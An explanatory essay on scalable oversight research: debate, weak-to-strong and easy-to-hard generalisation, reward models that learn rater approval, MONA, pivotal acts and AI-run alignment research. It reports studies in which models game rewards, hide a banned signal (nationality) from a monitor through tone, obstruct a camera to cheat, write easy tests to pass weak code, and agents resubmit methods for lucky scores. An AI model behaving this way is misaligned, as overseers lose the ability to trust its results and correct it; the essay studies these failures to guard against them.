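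Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had an article the judge could not see, though giving the judge the article worked better. On the other questions, it gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage. This is disappointing for consequential plans. A debate can point a reviewer to the right clause in a cable contract they haven't read, but hearing two experts disagree may not help a reviewer who doesn't understand why a network becomes unstable.

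The researchers also let the models choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people would use them. A consultant that chose the wrong answer convinced the judge as often as one that chose the right answer. In debate, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often and accepted right ones slightly less often. Training a system on its success as a consultant could therefore reinforce its mistakes, and training it on debates would carry less of that risk. Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate. They noted that their judges had no training in judging debates and that they had not used the verdicts to train the debaters, which is the method's main purpose.

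All of this depends on truth having some advantage in an argument. In the debates about stories, models were more persuasive when they had the right answer. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people who were unsure of the truth talked with a single chatbot, it persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the right answer. People gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

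These conversations had no second model to object, so they do not show that debate fails, but they do show how much a judge would depend on the opponent to catch false claims. Someone judging a consequential plan will usually start out unsure and probably won't notice a false claim that the opponent misses.

The gap between judges and systems may also become much wider than in these experiments. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Joshua Engels and colleagues, 2025) treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system, and gave both sides ratings like those of chess players. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead scores about 91% on average. The paper estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap if each overseer supervised a slightly stronger system, which then became the next overseer. The estimated success rate was about 52% for debate and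 between 9% and 14% for three other games, which involved hidden flaws in code, a wargame and the deception game Mafia. The rates fell further as the gap widened.

A chain of overseers closely resembles recursive reward modelling, so these estimates are a reason for caution about relying on it to cross a large gap. However, the estimates come from games, and nobody knows how to convert a game rating into skill at judging grid plans. Some researchers are working on safeguards that do not depend on approving everything in advance. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to supervise a system while it carries out a series of actions.

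### Sound parts that make a bad plan

A plan can fail even though every part of it looks sound. Suppose a plan gives a country 46 gigawatts of supply for a winter peak of 40. One reviewer asks what happens if the largest station fails. The country loses 3 gigawatts and still has 43. Another asks what happens in a week with little wind. The country loses 5 gigawatts and still has 41. Both reviewers correctly approve. But if the station fails during that week, the country has only 38 gigawatts, and some people lose power.

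*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with an AI that books a restaurant for a group. The AI has three sound procedures: asking a person what they like, finding a restaurant that suits everyone, and booking a table. If it uses them in that order, the group gets one table. If it books every restaurant that each person likes and then looks for one that suits everyone, the group gets many reservations. Someone who judged the three procedures separately would approve them in both cases.

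They call the hopeful assumption the part-to-complete generalisation hypothesis. It holds that if the solutions to the parts fit human values, the complete solution will too. They expect this to be true to some extent, but present no measurements and call for researchers to make them. They suggest a sandwiching test on risky tasks that experts can judge as a whole, with non-experts giving feedback on the parts. The book experiment is indirect evidence. It showed that a system trained on parts can produce some good wholes, but that the wholes are worse than the parts. However, it measured only the quality of summaries, which do no harm when they are poor.

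Mai and colleagues also suggest limiting how a system may combine parts. A rule against one kind of nested loop would have prevented the extra reservations. They warn against making the parts too simple, because the difficulty then lies in how the parts fit together, which nobody is judging. In the grid example, it would be better to give one reviewer the whole question of winter supply than to split the stations and the wind between separate reviewers.

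Leike and colleagues raised a related problem in 2018. If people forget to judge some aspect of a plan, training may push that aspect in any direction. They suggested having one AI list the aspects to judge and another look for omissions. But a list cannot cover every combination of parts. A plan with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Debate has an advantage here because the opponent only has to find one combination that fails, such as the broken station in the week with little wind, and show it to the judge. People can then check the sum for themselves.

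Comparisons within parts have a further problem, even when the parts do not interact, because they do not rank options from different parts. If people compare two designs for the undersea cable and then two designs for a gas station, they learn which cable and which gas station is better, but not whether the country should build a cable or a gas station. Yan and Lipton proved in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that comparisons within parts can leave a system with a loss that never shrinks, however many comparisons people make. Numerical scores would avoid this by putting the cable and the gas station on the same scale, if people could give such scores reliably.

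When feedback comes from comparisons, the remedy is to have people compare outlines as well as parts. An outline lists what each part of the plan should achieve, but not how. People could judge it as if the system will carry out every part perfectly, or they could account for the system's actual skill. Assuming perfection is easier for the judges, but the system learns more slowly. To halve the error that comes from the parts, it needs about 16 times as many comparisons of parts, but only four times as many if the judges know how well it performs. Both figures assume that someone has already divided the task into sensible goals that the system can reach.

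### Small errors in many parts

Even very reliable judges will make some mistakes in a plan with many parts. If a plan has 1,000 parts and each judgement is right 99.9% of the time, the chance that they are all right is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

or 37%, provided that the mistakes are independent. To have a 99% chance of getting all 1,000 right, the judges could make only about one mistake in 100,000.

Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would build up in this way. Yan and Lipton give a partly reassuring answer. When people score the parts, the losses from imperfect parts add up instead of multiplying. In the example, the judges make one mistake on average, which would do the country little harm if it reduced the plan's value by a thousandth. But the result depends on each part leaving things in the state the next part needs. Adding up losses is also the wrong measure for a plan that a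 single mistake can ruin, since such a plan would still fail 63% of the time.

If a second group of reviewers independently caught nine in ten of the remaining mistakes, the chance of getting everything right would rise from 37% to about 90%. The gain would be smaller if the two groups made some of the same errors. It may be better to design the plan to work despite some mistakes than to add more checks, as engineers do when they build grids with spare lines.

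### Flaws that neither side can find

The mistakes discussed so far were honest, but a debater can also make an argument complex on purpose to win. In *Debate update* (2020), Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments, long arguments with a flaw that neither side can locate.

Suppose a model claims that plan A is safe and supports this with a 1,000-step argument in which one step is wrong. Its opponent has good reason to doubt the conclusion, perhaps because similar grids have failed, but cannot tell which step is wrong. If it challenges a step at random, it will choose a sound one 999 times out of 1,000 and lose. It could tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent would say the same about a sound argument. Questioning the first model does not help either, because it may not be able to find the flaw itself.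 The first model can therefore win with a faulty argument if the argument is too complicated for anyone to search.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, but does not have to find the false one. If the prover disagrees, it has to choose one probability and say whether it is too high or too low. The prover then breaks up that smaller claim in turn, and the debate continues this way until it reaches a claim that a person can judge.

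In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being right. Together these imply only a 37% chance that the whole argument is right, so the estimator has expressed its doubt without pointing to a flaw. The prover then has to show that some particular estimate is badly wrong, which it can't do if it knows no more about the individual steps than the estimator does. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win this way without much more computing power than its opponent.

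The most important assumption is stability, which means roughly that small changes to the estimates must not change the conclusion much. The argument for plan A is not stable, because if the estimator raised each step's probability from 99.9% to 99.99%, the chance that the whole argument was right would rise from 37% to 90%. No debate could reliably settle so small a difference at each step. The prover would have to find a more stable argument, perhaps one based on several separate reasons to expect enough power in winter, any one of which would be sufficient. The guarantee also requires that people judge the smallest claims correctly and that training produces debaters that play well.

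A claim may be true even if no one can find a sturdy argument for it. Debate then couldn't show that a safe plan is safe, and people would have to reject the plan or take the risk. For a power grid, they could usually ask for a plan with more spare capacity, which would be easier to defend. But a plan that needs 1,000 things to go right in secret, against people trying to stop it, can't have much room for error, so even an honest prover might have only a fragile argument.

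## The case that a judge trained on easy tasks carries over to hard ones

Debate and decomposition still require people to judge some part of every large plan. Supporters of easy-to-hard generalisation hope to remove this requirement. People would compare only plans they can judge reliably, such as two ways of resurfacing a street. A reward model trained on their comparisons would then compare two national grid plans without further human help.

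If a judge trained on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, that would partly solve the problem in Yudkowsky's essay contest, where judges reward essays that share the judges' own mistakes. The organisation could train its reward model only on questions that the judges are sure to get right. It would have to know which questions those are, but not the answers to the others.

### Why easy examples might be enough

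Before a language model receives any feedback, it learns to predict vast amounts of text, including engineering manuals, budgets and inquiries into collapsed bridges. Predicting this text well probably requires some internal representation of what makes a plan fail. If so, human comparisons only have to indicate which of the many things the model already represents should determine the score it gives a plan, rather than teach it what a good plan is.

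Learning a word in a foreign language can work the same way. Someone who knows what a bicycle is can learn the Dutch word for it, *fiets*, from two or three ordinary bicycles, and will then apply it correctly to a tandem. Someone who had never seen a wheeled vehicle would need many more examples.

If judgment learned on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, a reward model trained on easy cases should rank answers to hard cases nearly as well as one trained on hard cases. Researchers can test this wherever they have hard cases with known answers. The first such experiments appeared in 2023 and 2024.

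### From third grade to college

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested language models, mainly Llama 2 (an open model from 2023), on school science questions, high-school and college questions in science and mathematics, trivia, and mathematical word problems. Because there is no agreed measure of difficulty, they tried seven. Six reflected difficulty for humans, such as school grade, an expert's rating or the number of reasoning steps, and the seventh reflected difficulty for other models. The measures often differed on which questions were hardest, but the models did worse on harder questions by every measure.

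The researchers showed the model eight or ten solved examples, or trained it on 160, and then tested it on hard questions only. They compared its accuracy after easy examples, after hard examples and after none:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

A result of 100% means that easy examples helped as much as hard ones. Most results were between 70% and 100%.

The widest jump in difficulty was from primary school to college. On college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and third-grade ones (for children of about eight) recovered 57%. Easy examples therefore helped less as the difference in difficulty grew, though third-grade examples still gave more than half the benefit of college ones.

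Training on easy examples can even work better than training on hard ones if people make more mistakes on the hard ones. When 10% of the high-school answers and 20% of the college answers were wrong, training on the high-school questions gave higher accuracy on college questions than training on the college questions did. This supports using small plans to train a judge of large ones, since people would presumably make more mistakes about the large ones.

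Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen some test questions in their original training text and remembered the answers. They also warn that the results may not extend to questions that people can hardly ever answer reliably, however much effort they put in, such as unsolved scientific problems. Their models also answered questions themselves, whereas a reward model judges answers it did not write.

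### A judge of mathematics

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a judge trained on easy problems could score solutions to harder ones. They expected a judge to carry over better than a solver, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. They used MATH, a set of competition problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The judge learned from solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3, and people had marked each line of many of these solutions as right or wrong. It then scored solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5.

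One level 5 problem was to find the length of a hallway that a robot travels down in 90 seconds, given that it takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre. The correct answer is 10 metres. When a language model attempted the problem many times, 139 attempts gave the answer 36, most likely by mixing up hours and seconds, and 99 gave 10. A simple vote would have chosen 36. The researchers instead weighted each vote by the score it received from a judge trained only on easier problems, and the correct answer won with a total of 23.7 to 11.3.

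With such a judge and 1,024 attempts per problem, the larger of two models solved 52.5% of a test set covering all five levels, compared with 46% for a simple vote among 256 attempts. The judge helped more on the hard problems than on the easy ones. Every judge in this part of the study was trained only on easy problems, so the result shows that such a judge is useful on hard problems, but not how close it comes to a judge trained on them.

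The researchers also used the judge to train a smaller model by reinforcement learning. The trained model solved 34% of the problems, slightly more than the 33% solved by the best earlier system of its kind, which had trained on every level. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on the easier problems (levels 1 to 3), but only from 14.9% to 16% on the harder ones (levels 4 and 5). A judge can reward a good solution only if the smaller model writes one, which may explain part of the difference.

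A similar test on programming problems also favoured the judge trained on easy tasks, but the hardest category had only 100 problems. Choosing the attempt the judge rated highest out of 16 raised the number solved there from one to three.

### Weak supervisors and the trouble with reward models

People may have to give feedback on some hard tasks anyway, and they will make mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a strong model could learn from such feedback without copying the mistakes. They used a small model as a stand-in for fallible people. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the student outperforms the small model that supervised it.

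To measure it, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling on what it could achieve. The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student makes up:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one experiment, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time supervised a more modern one. The student reached 60.7%, and its ceiling was 63.7%. The calculation is

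(60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1 ≈ 0.58

so the student recovered about 58% of the gap, even though more than four in ten of the supervisor's answers were wrong. This percentage is not comparable with those from the school questions, because Hase and colleagues measured from the same model without examples instead of from a weaker supervisor.

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family:

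| Task | Gap recovered with plain training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer is correct | Often above 50% for the largest students |
| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 40% with stronger ones |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

On the language tasks, the result improved when the student got credit for being confident in its own answers, even when the supervisor disagreed. In the hardest case, with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

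Reward modelling, which means predicting people's preferences, is the task closest to judging plans, and it had by far the worst results. Giving the student extra practice at predicting the text of the replies, without revealing which ones people preferred, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping training at the best moment brought the total to between 30% and 40%, but the researchers could find that moment only by checking against the correct answers, which nobody would have for a consequential plan.

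Burns and colleagues also tried raising the student's size in stages, with each student supervising the next, much like the chains of overseers in recursive reward modelling. This method helped with chess but not with reward modelling. They concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to systems beyond human ability without further work. They left open why reward models did so much worse than the other models. One possible reason is that people's preferences between chatbot replies mix accuracy, tone and length, so they may not match any single concept the model has already learned.

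The chess experiments also tested easy-to-hard generalisation directly, with correct answers throughout. Chess puzzles have difficulty ratings on the same scale as players. The researchers trained models on puzzles rated below cut-offs between 800 and 1,300 and tested them on puzzles rated 2,000 or more. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than their training examples, often up to a rating of 1,500. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than models with no puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse. Training within the easy range would not have shown where the improvement ended.

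### Newer tests of reward models

A judge of consequential plans would have to work on cases unlike its training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models perform under a much milder change, using three collections of comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A small reward model learned from one collection and labelled more pairs from it, and a larger model learned from those labels. The researchers then tested the larger model on new pairs from the same collection and on the other two collections of the same kind, which differed in their questions, reply styles and labelling rules.

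With plain training, the students fell on average 1 percentage point short of the ceiling on their own collection and 6.4 points short on the others. Weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points. The rest came from the change of collection, and students with correct labels would have lost it too. This is discouraging for someone hoping to train a judge on street repairs and use it on power grids, because labeling the street repairs more carefully would not remove most of the loss.

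The researchers reduced the shortfall to about 5.5 points by penalising the student when its internal representations moved too far from those it had before training. This fits the idea that the original model has useful concepts and that training on a narrow set of comparisons can damage them. But in one case the student still did worse than the small model that had supervised it on a new collection.

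Their results also show that the gap-recovered measure can mislead. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap by gaining only about 1.2 points, because its ceiling was less than a tenth of a point above its supervisor's score. On another collection, the same student did slightly worse than its supervisor.

Reward models also have trouble when the request changes what a good answer would be. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 of them on 1,097 tasks. Each task had four replies in different styles, and the model had to give the highest score to the one that suited the request. For example, one request asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while another asked for an explanation for a community safety workshop for teenagers. The best results were 70% for picking the more suitable of two replies, where guessing would give 50%, and 49% for picking the most suitable of all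 four, where guessing would give 25%.

These mistakes concern style, and choosing the wrong tone for teenagers does little harm. But whether a plan is good also depends on its users' needs. A grid plan that suits a country with cheap borrowing may ruin one where borrowing is expensive. If a reward model has learned a general idea of a good answer and gives too little weight to the request, it could score the same plan highest for both countries.

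The judgments of the grader of whole research reports described earlier also often differed from people's, even though it was trained on comparisons of such reports and did not have to generalize from easier tasks.

### What makes a case hard

The studies use the word "hard" for several different things:

| Study | Training cases | Test cases | Source of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Easier questions, some from third grade | Harder questions, up to college level | Answer keys |
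| Sun and colleagues | Mathematics at levels 1 to 3 | Mathematics at levels 4 and 5 | Answer keys |
| Burns and colleagues, chess | Puzzles rated 1,300 or less | Puzzles rated 2,000 or more | Known best moves |
| Burns and colleagues, reward models | ChatGPT replies with a weak model's labels | Other ChatGPT replies | People's preferences |
| Le and colleagues | One collection of comparisons | Other collections | Preferences recorded in those collections |

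A level 5 math problem takes more skill than a level 2 problem, but the standard for a correct step is the same in both. A judge that has learned to notice when a solution mixes hours and seconds can use that ability at any level. Each problem also has a definite answer, so the researchers knew that the judge was right.

A national grid plan takes more skill to judge than a street repair, and it also depends on things that hardly matter for a street repair, such as whether the decision can be reversed later, how rivals will respond, and whether a rare event could ruin everything. A judge trained on street repairs could ignore all three and still get nearly every comparison right, even though any of them might determine which grid plan is better. To judge grid plans well, it would have to learn from the easy examples a concept of a good plan that includes considerations that made almost no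 difference in any of them.

Delay causes another difficulty. Using examples to bring out knowledge works only if the model already has it, and Hase and colleagues say that their examples brought out existing knowledge, without claiming that they taught new skills. A model may well be able to recognise a sound proof, but it may be unable to predict the price of gas in the seventh year of a grid plan or how an untested undersea cable will age. If nobody knows these things and the model cannot work them out, no choice of examples will bring them out.

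The large stakes also change how good a result has to be. Suppose an untrained judge picks the better plan 60% of the time and a judge trained on large plans picks it 90% of the time. A judge trained on small plans that recovers 90% of that gap is right 87% of the time, since 60 + 0.9 × 30 = 87. That would be an excellent result for chatbot replies. But over 1,000 comparisons of large plans, this judge would make 30 more mistakes than the one trained on large plans, and we can't tell from the percentage whether those mistakes are minor or include every plan with a fatal flaw.

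### Learning what is good or what raters approve

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of small plans and choose the better plan every time. A reward model could fit these comparisons equally well by scoring how good each plan is or how likely the raters are to approve it, because both scores rank every pair the same way. The scores differ only on plans that would fool the raters, such as one that plays down the cost of closing old power stations. Christiano and other theorists worried that a model trained on human judgements might learn to imitate those judgements, and called such a model a human simulator.

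One reply is that to predict human approval, a model has to represent both what is good, at least roughly, and where people go wrong. If training favours simpler explanations, the model may leave out the human mistakes. Burns and colleagues found some support for this. Larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed more with the correct answers than with the labels it was trained on.

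But approval may not be the more complicated concept for a language model. It has learned largely by predicting what people write, so it may represent human opinion in great detail and the behaviour of a power grid only vaguely. Burns and colleagues similarly note that the student models in their experiments had never practised imitating small models, whereas future systems will have had a great deal of practice at predicting people. Copying the supervisor may therefore be a bigger danger in reality than in their tests.

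The tie between the two concepts also depends on the comparisons being free of predictable mistakes. Suppose the raters make 20 such mistakes among the 1,000 comparisons, all by preferring plans with an attractive summary. Let each version of the reward model give a probability of 90% to the choice it expects. On the 980 correct comparisons, the two versions do equally well. On each of the 20 mistakes, the version that predicts approval gives the raters' choice a probability of 0.9, and the version that predicts quality gives it 0.1. The recorded choices are therefore more probable under the approval version by a factor of

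(0.9 / 0.1)^20 = 9^20 ≈ 10^19

Any preference for simplicity would have to outweigh that factor. With ten times as many comparisons and the same mistake rate, the factor would be 9^200. Neural network training does not compare explanations this precisely, but the calculation shows why predictable mistakes could matter more than a 2% rate suggests.

In experiments where the student was much stronger than its weak supervisor, the student's accuracy as a reward model often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical study, likewise concludes that the student should not be trained for too long on weak labels, and that the quality of the supervisor limits what the student can achieve. Someone training a judge of plans should therefore prefer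 a small set of comparisons that people almost certainly got right to a large set with a few predictable mistakes.

Rewarding the student's confidence is a less certain remedy. It reduced copying of the supervisor on the language tasks, where the student's own answers were often better. If a reward model already leaned towards predicting approval, the same method could strengthen that tendency.

### An experiment that could separate them

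To find out whether a reward model has learned what is good or what raters approve of, researchers need cases where they know the right answer and raters predictably choose the wrong one. They could collect pairs of short engineering proposals with known results and ask people without engineering training to compare them. They would train the reward model only on pairs where these raters chose correctly, then test it on pairs where most of them chose wrongly. A model that had learned what is good would pick the better proposal in most test pairs, while one that had learned what raters approve of would pick the worse one. A model that had learned neither would be right about half the time.

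The researchers could then put a few of the raters' mistakes back into the training data and see how many it takes to change the result. They could also make the test proposals gradually larger, to see whether a model that had learned what is good on small proposals still applied it to larger ones.

Burns and colleagues ran a similar test when they checked how often student models copied their supervisors' mistakes. But the supervisors were small models, and the training labels contained their mistakes. The researchers suggested checking whether human supervisors would give similar results, for example by having third-grade children supervise strong models. None of the experiments described here used human raters to separate the two concepts in this way.

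The experiments on reward models cannot settle the question either, because the correct answers in them are people's preferences, or labels meant to represent those preferences. A student that recovered 100% of the gap in predicting ChatGPT preferences would predict what raters approve as well as the ceiling model does, but its score would not show whether the raters were right.

The engineering test avoids this problem because the results of the proposals are known. But it can include only mistakes that someone has already discovered, and those may not include errors particular to national grid plans.

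## The case for replacing one large plan with steps people can judge

A country can make the decisions in a ten-year grid plan one at a time. It can build one new line, see how it performs over a winter, and then decide whether to close a coal station. Nobody has to compare two complete plans, and a mistake about the first line does limited damage. Christiano and Critch think humanity could protect itself from dangerous AI in a similar way. If they are right, people would only need a judge of modest steps, which is much closer to what comparison training already provides.

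### Reducing the risk without a pivotal act

Yudkowsky argues that people could not check a plan powerful enough to be a pivotal act. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano replies that no single act has to be pivotal, because many contributions can each lower the risk. Well-behaved AI systems could advance alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. They could also demonstrate the danger convincingly and use up the resources and opportunities that a hostile AI would need to grow explosively.

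Christiano also objects that the laboratory carrying out the act would need overwhelming power to stop everyone else, which would also let it dictate terms to the whole world. States would correctly see this as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond. Christiano admits that restricting powerful computers through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives humanity's survival.

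In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch argues that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. His example is a laboratory that intends to shut down its rivals by force, perhaps by hacking their computers or sending tiny robots to destroy their chips. The rivals would find out, because staff change jobs. Fearing for their safety and their say in the future, they would race harder and take more risks. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to attack the rest of the world, and once those people had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

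Critch accepts that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI appears, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But the first laboratory does not therefore have to stop the others by itself. It will probably develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI, and it can show these to influential outsiders who can help bring in regulation. Critch also agrees that humanity should have an emergency means of destroying AI hardware, but he does not want AGI developers to build it.

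Critch's later essay, *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, gives the example of a far more secure internet and a worldwide network of devices that can use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. A single laboratory that imposed this network would be performing a pivotal act. But one company could design the devices and several states could install them, each taking a smaller step that it could judge for itself. Critch says this process would be safer and more practical than leaving everything to one laboratory, though he does not predict that it would succeed.

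Yudkowsky replied that gradual measures may not stop the least careful developer. If they restrained one company, an open-source group might destroy the world a year later. In a comment on the essay, he also asked who would control the pulse network, how it would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. He said he talks about burning all GPUs to be open about how scary such measures are, and that Critch's proposal may sound less scary only because it is vaguer. Commenters on Critch's earlier essay said that people who favour pivotal acts usually do so because they think attempts to persuade institutions will fail.

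Suppose nine developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a tenth has a 10% chance. The total risk is about 10.8%. If the nine careful developers halve their own risk, the total falls only to about 10.4%. To lower it much further, gradual steps have to reduce the tenth developer's risk or protect everyone from its mistakes, as a more secure internet might. Better judgement of the careful developers' plans would not do either by itself.

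### Rewarding forecasts instead of results

A series of small steps can also hide a scheme. An AI might take a harmless-looking step because it makes a later trick possible. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a training method that removes the reward for such schemes.

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. An overseer, who may be a person or a model, looks at each action and forecasts how useful it will be for the rest of the task. The forecast becomes part of the reward for that action. Later results do not affect it. At each step, the two kinds of training teach the system to choose the action that maximises these quantities:

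| Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|
| r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …] | r(sₜ, aₜ) + A(sₜ, aₜ) |

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action, and r is the immediate reward. In the left-hand column, E means the average over what might happen next, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. In the right-hand column, A is the overseer's approval, which replaces all the later rewards.

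Suppose an AI that runs a power grid has to choose meters to record power cuts, and its later rewards depend on how few cuts the meters record. Either choice earns an immediate reward of 1. Accurate meters would lead to later rewards of 5, and meters that miss short cuts would lead to 8, because the records would look better. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the totals are 6 and 9, so the AI learns to choose the faulty meters. MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's forecast of each choice's value. The overseer might forecast 5 for the accurate meters and 4 for the faulty ones, which seem a little less useful. The totals are then 6 and 5, so the AI learns to choose the accurate meters.

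The overseer only had to see no reason to prefer the faulty meters, and did not have to discover the trick. With forecasts, training also does not have to wait ten years to find out how a grid plan went, although this helps only if the forecasts are good.

### Tests in three small worlds

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings where they knew how a system could cheat. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they covered only easy cases. Ordinary training taught it to write very easy tests, which its poor programs then passed. Models trained with MONA earned lower rewards in training but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests.

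In the second setting, the model rewrote each loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

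In the third setting, a simulated agent had to push one block into a hole. The game ended when a camera detected a block in the hole, so an agent could get more reward by obstructing the camera's view and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the original team's data for agents controlled by neural networks. The agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. The agent trained with MONA never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

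The MONA agent had an ideal overseer, whose forecasts the researchers calculated from the correct behaviour. Heath replaced this overseer with learned judges, which were models trained on examples to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. In his best run with a learned judge, the agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so more training might have helped. His result doesn't show whether a learned judge can provide enough foresight for MONA to work well.

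Rewarding results can bring the cheating back, even with short-sighted training. In another version of the loan test, a fixed copy of the model finished each task, and the researchers used its result as the approval. The system being trained learned to influence the copy through its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. A prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would bet on a high score, and an overseer who relied on their prices would unknowingly reward the trick.

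### What the overseer cannot foresee

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have predicted that the move would turn out badly, so a system trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

MONA can train a system to do better than its overseer could alone. Suppose an expert can accurately forecast how well they would do after each possible move, but does not always choose the best one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system that always chose the move with the highest total of immediate reward and forecast would do at least as well as the expert. With perfect forecasts, it would find the best possible strategy. But MONA gives the system no incentive to learn a strategy whose value the overseer does not foresee. If the overseer always forgets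 the cost of closing old power stations, the system will learn to ignore it too.

MONA also doesn't prevent a system from misleading its overseer within a single step. The system still gains by convincing the overseer that the step will turn out well, for example by telling them what they want to hear. A ten-year plan submitted as one document would be one very large step. Developers would have to divide it into actions small enough that people can judge each one and none could cause unacceptable harm by itself. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this requirement could severely constrain systems much more capable than people.

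They also offer no guarantee that the system will avoid long schemes, since it might have other reasons to pursue one or might find one by accident. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also accepts that a very powerful agent could still exploit approval. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, whose mistakes people can usually still notice and fix. MONA may reduce performance, and the least careful developer would have the least reason to accept that.

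### Alignment research by AI systems

Alignment research is already a test of the step-by-step approach. AI agents can run experiments and write up the results, people can judge each result, and what they learn might help make the next system safe. Christiano expects AI to help with this research well before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous. He also thinks checking research is usually much easier than doing it.

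The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that how well people can judge research depends on the kind of research. With empirical work, they can make predictions and see whether they come true, or in the simplest case see whether a score goes up. With conceptual work, such as an argument that a new kind of AI is safe, they may only be able to think about it and debate it. Carlsmith thinks people have a poor record at this, and gives philosophy and political debate as examples. Conceptual work can sometimes lead to empirical tests, as when Einstein's theory of relativity made predictions about the planet Mercury that astronomers could check. Carlsmith hopes to automate empirical research first and use its results to help with conceptual work.

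Two studies from the summer of 2026 used the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, on very different research tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked it to fix ten known problems in small language models, such as deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed and tried training methods, and received a score based on three to five tests whose questions they could not see.

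On all ten problems, the agents' highest-scoring method also improved results on an extra test they didn't know about. The researchers compared the agents with 28 experienced people, who spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. However, the comparison favours the agents because only they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, and because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck.

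Some agents tried to raise their scores without improving their methods. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. In some cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. The researchers could recognise this as cheating because they had decided in advance what counted as success.

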